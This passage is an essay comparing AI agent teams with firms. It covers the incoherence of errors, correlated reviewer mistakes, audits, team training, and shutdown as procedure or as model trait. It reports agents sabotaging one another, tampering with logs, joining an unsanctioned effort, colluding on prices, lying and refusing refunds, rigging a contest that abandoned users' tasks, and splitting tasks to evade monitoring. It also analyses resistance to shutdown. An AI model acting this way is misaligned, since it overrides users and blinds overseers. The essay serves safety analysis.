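Such differences can arise even when one agent does both jobs, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much this contributes to models' errors. Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2023 survey asked people to rank coherence, was one of the researchers. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

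error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, or noise, measures how widely answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is zero. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 100 percent. If it alternates between 100 and 120, squared bias and variance are both 100, and its incoherence is 50 percent.

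Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, adapting the formula to each kind of task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The researchers call this their most robust result.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To account for this, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a clearly higher share of variance, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. However, a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced that share in most models. An unusually long attempt may therefore be partly a symptom of the model's inconsistency rather than its cause.

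Larger models didn't consistently have a lower share of error due to variance. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed about the same or rose, though that trend was noisy.

With o4-mini, averaging n answers cut the variance to 1/n of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as statistics predicts. If a model's error consists of 40 units of squared bias and 60 of variance, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 15 and the incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, from 60 to 27 percent. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

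A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that incoherence, the share of error due to variance, reveals little about how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly makes any errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. Incoherence can also rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 50 to 10 and variance from 50 to 20, total error drops from 100 to 30, but incoherence rises from 50 to 67 percent.

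The post also argues that model size either had no effect on incoherence or reduced it in most of the experiments, and that none of the results support predictions about superintelligent AI. One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of these points. The researcher conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested that the study really measured how consistent errors are across samples. Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error-incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

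The objection about the size of errors is right, but the share of error due to variance can still help someone choose a remedy, since averaging reduces variance but not bias. The share can't show how dangerous a model is or whether its preferences are consistent. A purchasing clerk who follows the circular supplier rule perfectly, for example, has no variance, yet the firm keeps paying to switch suppliers.

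One commenter under the post distinguishes relative from absolute coherence, which suits firms and agent teams better than treating coherence as one thing. Relative coherence is how well something's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to make many parts work together at all. Google probably has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. Similarly, an agent team might accomplish more than a single agent while leaving more easy improvements unmade.

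### Counting a team's contradictions

None of these experiments tested whether a team's preferences are more consistent than those of its members. Researchers could test this by giving each agent and the whole team the same pairs of options, then counting the circles in each set of choices. For the bank, the options might be three loan plans that differ in profit and in risk to borrowers.

Experiments comparing a team of agents with its members would have to repeat each choice, because noise alone can produce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to B, B to C and A to C, but each of its answers is independently wrong with probability q. The chance that its three answers form a circle is q(1 − q), or 9 percent if q is 10 percent. If the team takes the majority of three independent answers to each question, the chance of a wrong answer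 falls to 2.8 percent and the chance of a circle to 2.7 percent. A team of identical agents could therefore be more coherent than any one of them simply because it is less noisy.

A team of agents with different roles could do worse. If a finance agent, a sales agent and a compliance agent ranked the plans as Ann, Bill and Carla ranked their company's options, each agent would be consistent, but their majority vote would go in a circle every time. More samples wouldn't help, because the circle comes from the voting rule rather than noise.

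The researchers could also test whether the team uses its records. They could offer it a good plan, let it choose another, and later offer the first plan again on worse terms. A team that used its records well would refuse the worse version, as Thornley's policy requires.

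## Where agent teams differ from firms

A developer can give AI agents the same departments, reviewers and records as a firm. But the agents may all be copies of one model, they have no careers, and the developer can retrain them. These differences from employees affect how coherently a team decides and whether it would accept correction and shutdown as readily as a firm obeys its board.

### Copies of one model

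The members of Cyert and March's coalition want different things, so the firm's goals conflict. Copies of one model have the same training and should want much the same things unless someone gives them different instructions. They also tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, each agent could build anything impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

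A team like this should contradict itself less than a firm does. For example, copies with the same instructions would probably price the same risk far more consistently than the insurer's underwriters did.

If the choice that agents tend to make is a bad one, nearly every agent makes it. When Anthropic's agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that many OpenAI agents joined one unsanctioned effort in July 2026.

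Copies of one model can also end up with conflicting goals. Anthropic told three copies to convert the same program to another programming language, but gave each a different language and didn't mention the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was blocking them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The conflict came entirely from the instructions, so a manager agent that writes careless task descriptions could leave a team of copies as divided as any firm.

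### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first misses, and a copy of the same model may not. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 15 fairly small open models. They asked the models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and combined the answers of up to 30 copies of each model.

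If a share ρ of the variation in a model's errors is common to all its answers to the same question, N copies are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For the typical model ρ was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth only about 1.1 independent estimates. Combining their answers reduced the error by 1.7 percent, whereas answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, which makes 30 such answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

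Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent. The answers did not become much more accurate, because debate hardly changed the error that the copies shared.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded others also overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers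 they would have given too.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among newer models that judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07. If two reviewers each approve 30 percent of bad projects and both must sign off, 9 percent of bad projects get through when the reviewers' errors are independent, 10.5 percent when the correlation is 0.07, and 17.8 percent when it is 0.42. But open models made more mistakes, and the most independent panel wasn't always the most accurate.

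A team can also fail to use what its members know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

If any reviewer can block a bad project, the risk is that all of them miss the problem at once. A developer can't work out how likely this is from the correlations between pairs of reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all serious mistakes, and any two of them both miss a quarter. Two different cases fit these figures. In one, all three reviewers miss the same quarter of the mistakes, and exactly one reviewer misses each of the rest. In the other, all three catch the same quarter, and exactly two miss each of the rest, so at least one reviewer catches every mistake.

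Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven such problems. With so few problems, a few mistakes in the answer key could change the result, but a developer who relies on pairwise correlations may still expect too much of a large panel.

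Reviewers that work in different ways may make more independent errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared its own method of checking reasoning with two AI judges that assessed each solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that an engineer might catch more of a finance chief's errors than a second finance chief would. For software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given.

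When a team consists of copies of one model, the mistakes they share mainly affect accuracy. If every copy underprices flood damage by the same amount, the team is coherent but wrong. But a model may also be inconsistent, for example if it values an hour of downtime more when the request describes the plant as "historic". A reviewer that runs on the same model is likely to approve both values. Using copies therefore removes many contradictions between members but not the model's own inconsistencies.

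### Members without careers

Managers sometimes turn down good bets or hold on to failing businesses to protect themselves, but an agent has no job or pay to lose. A developer can also ask a new copy of the agent, which never saw the purchase price, whether to sell the business. That should make the sunk costs in Guenzel's study easier to ignore.

However, careers also give people a reason to be honest. A sales director who exaggerates every year eventually loses her colleagues' trust. Anthropic points out that agents, by contrast, have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

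Role prompts can recreate the conflicts of interest that agents would otherwise lack. If a developer tells one agent to prevent shortages and another to keep stock low, the first has a reason to exaggerate its sales forecast even though it has no bonus at stake. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that a firm's incentives come largely from contracts, while an agent's come from the reward function its designers specify. The developer therefore has to change the agents' instructions or training, since changing a pay scheme would have no effect.

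Agents may fail to share what they know even when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups make the same mistake, so this reason to doubt a committee still applies when its members have no careers to protect.

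A firm can also set two teams against each other to expose weak arguments, but copies of the same model may not stay rivals for long. In an Anthropic pricing game, three to eight agents were each supposed to maximize their own profit. Those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched one another's prices to the penny.

### Complete logs and cheap audits

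An agent team can keep a record of every message, file and action, whereas much of what matters in a firm happens in unrecorded conversations. An auditor could search the team's logs for options it refused. Thornley's policy requires a record of these refusals, which firms keep poorly.

A developer who audits an agent team can also repeat its decisions. She can measure noise by giving one case to a hundred copies in an afternoon, or run the team again without its reviewer to see which bad projects it would have approved. Researchers who study company boards have no such record of the bad deals that boards prevented.

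Somebody still has to compare the different agents' records, as with the entries in a firm's accounts. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes hackers who had one Claude agent split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for other agents. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent separately fails against this trick. Managers use the same trick when they split a large project to avoid needing a second signature.

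Logs may also become less useful. Anderson warns that training agents to communicate within tight limits could produce messages that people can't easily interpret. Greenblatt reports that some agents in the July effort tried to tamper with logs. Because audits rely on logs, agents shouldn't be able to edit them.

### Training the whole team

Firms can train, promote and dismiss employees, but they can't adjust an employee's mind after every task. A developer can do something close to this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. She can reward each agent for its own part of the work or for the team's result.

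Rewarding agents for the team's result should make the team more coherent. Suppose agents ran the fan company's departments and each received a reward based on the company's total profit. The sales agent would have no reason to exaggerate, because the cost of extra stock would reduce its own reward. After enough practice, the agents might settle on steady production without anyone writing a rule.

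A team reward makes it harder to tell which agent deserves credit, though. If a coding agent's work is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer that approves everything gets the team reward 90 percent of the time. A reviewer that catches half the mistakes and never rejects good work raises this to 95 percent. Detecting that difference in training takes many tasks. If the developer instead rewards the reviewer for each mistake it reports, the reviewer may learn to report mistakes that aren't there. Anderson also expects rewards for individual contributions to encourage free riding and false claims of credit.

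AI companies have publicly described a more limited form of joint training, in which models learn to work as subagents that take tasks from a coordinating agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to other agents in July. Deference helps a team work together, but it also lets one agent's bad idea spread.

A team that has learned to work smoothly may also be harder to interrupt. Lin, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that jointly trained agents may have to adapt to outside instructions mid-task. If five robots have learned to carry a heavy load together and someone tells one of them to stop, the other four need to have learned what to do next.

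### Developers and customers choose

Markets select among firms slowly, and luck hides many of the firms' mistakes. Developers can select among agent teams much faster because they can run thousands of tests before releasing a product, and then give any improvement to every copy at once.

Being able to change agents quickly helps only with behavior the developer measures. Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in a simulated business contest after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left certain training out of a later model. Contradictions between separate jobs are much harder to notice than this failure, which happened in a test that people were watching.

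Customers mostly see their own jobs, and they reward teams that finish them. This selection should remove contradictions that spoil a single job, such as two agents using different fiscal years, but it does little about contradictions between different customers' jobs. The business results in Shen and colleagues' study suggest that it may even favor a team that ignores a limit, if doing so raises the measured score.

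### Shutdown as a company procedure

A board can dismiss a chief executive even if she thinks it is making a terrible mistake. Once the board tells the bank, she can no longer move the company's money, and someone else runs the company. A court can freeze the company's accounts whether or not its managers agree. The company can be corrected because of how people have arranged its powers, without anyone having to change what the chief executive wants.

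If an agent team's coherence also comes from its procedures, developers can write those procedures so that people can correct the team or shut it down. For example, a person outside the team could hold the passwords, every task could expire after an hour, and agents could need permission to start other agents. The person outside could stop the team by withdrawing its computing time, or change its goal by rewriting the tickets.

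In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each of which does a limited task. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third develop better design software. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could do, but none would need a goal that lasted beyond its own task. Very capable services could form a coherent whole without any agent having a reason to resist being switched off.

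The evidence on firms gives some support to the strongest case for treating corrigibility as a procedure. Budgets and accounts make firms more coherent without making their managers more coherent, and managers can rewrite a budget. But this doesn't show that an agent team will remain as easy to change as a budget.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows that the same idea can apply inside a single agent. Holtman adds a safety layer to an agent that maximizes expected utility, and proves that in many settings the layer cancels the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goal. The agent also has a reason to protect key parts of the layer. But Holtman warns that a hostile environment may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

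### Companies and superintelligence

The comparison with firms may fail because companies obey the law for reasons that AI systems lack. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that companies don't meet the conditions of the coherence theorems. Their directors won't do everything possible to keep the company alive, and they personally face much of the pressure to obey the law. A chief executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison, while the shareholders would get most of the gain.

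On this view, companies can be corrected partly because they are incoherent. A manager who has a family and fears prison won't reliably pursue the company's goal, which is good when the goal requires doing something terrible. An agent has no such private interests, and training it on the team's results would bring its aims even closer to the team's.

Yudkowsky also thinks companies are too weak to tell us much about superintelligence. They do better than any individual on work that many people can share, such as airliner design. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go only a little better than its best player. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that SpaceX is superintelligent at designing rockets, but adds that a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*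 applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories of speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and concludes that companies come closest to the collective kind.

A company also faces rivals, governments and courts whose people think as fast as its own. A superintelligent system could think much faster, improve its own algorithms and run large numbers of perfectly cooperative copies. These differences are reasons to doubt that a board's methods would control such a system, but weaker reasons to doubt procedures for today's agent teams, whose copies still sabotage one another in disputes over programming languages.

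### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible team

Even if every agent accepts correction, the team may not. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this in an extension of a well-known model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It is unsure how valuable its action is. The person knows the value but sometimes decides wrongly. If the agent's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, the agent waits when

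|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Suppose σ is $2 million and β is $1 million, so the person approves an action worth $1 million about 73 percent of the time. The agent then waits unless it expects to gain or lose more than $2 million.

Suppose two such agents each expect their own action to gain $1.5 million, and either would wait if the other were switched off. Suppose also that the two actions together produce an extra $2 million, as a new factory and a new railway might. If each agent expects the other to act, it expects its own action to add $3.5 million, so it acts without waiting. Neither then has a reason to change its choice.

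Agrawal and colleagues show that in their two-agent model, corrigibility carries over from the agents to the group if the values of their actions add up. They call this a knife-edge case because the result fails in several settings where the actions affect each other's value. Most teams exist because their members' work is worth more together, so the values of their actions don't just add up.

The result is a stronger argument against relying on agents' dispositions than against relying on procedures, because every agent in the model can act without approval. A bank that refuses to pay without a second signature removes that option, however much the two agents expect to gain.

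A procedure works only while the team can't bypass or replace it. In several of Anthropic's experiments with conflicting instructions, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. The agent working in Rust had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The contest was orderly, but the agents had designed it themselves and no user had approved it.

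### Shutdown as a trait of the model

Developers might instead train corrigibility into each model. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives and ranks deference to people and keeping the off switch available above doing its task. An agent that always puts deference first can be as coherent as an insurer that always puts profit before size. Nayebi extends the corrigibility guarantee to agents that create other agents, which a team would need. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance.

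Such proofs depend on their assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines an approach in which an AI system learns what a person wants from her behavior. The system accepts correction if they interact only once, the person is rational and giving feedback is no burden to her. Small changes to these assumptions can make it reject correction.

Whether coherence is a procedure of the team or a trait of the model matters most if training moves it from the team into the model. An agent that practices on thousands of team tasks might learn to pursue one goal consistently in any setting. Rewriting the team's tickets would then no longer change its goal. Anderson raises a related worry that agents trained to resist exploitation by other agents may become less likely to change their current goals or accept correction.

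The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that trained AI systems will probably have values that depend on the situation rather than one fixed goal, as humans and other animals do. One commenter replies that reinforcement learning probably makes a model's goals narrower and sharper than learning to predict text does, though those goals may still conflict. Neither the post nor the comment offers measurements, and the post calls for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with more training.

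Those who trust procedures would need to show that a whole team, including any agents it has started, stops when someone tells it to, even when its members expect to gain by finishing. The test should use agents that could find a way around the rules. The procedures also can't reduce performance much, or customers will choose teams without them.

Those who expect training on team results to defeat the procedures would need to test a model before and after that training. They could give both versions the same choices outside any team, count the contradictions, and try to switch each version off during a task. If the trained version contradicted itself less and resisted shutdown more, that would be good evidence that the coherence had moved into the model. If it became more consistent only inside the team, developers could still change what the team does by rewriting its procedures.
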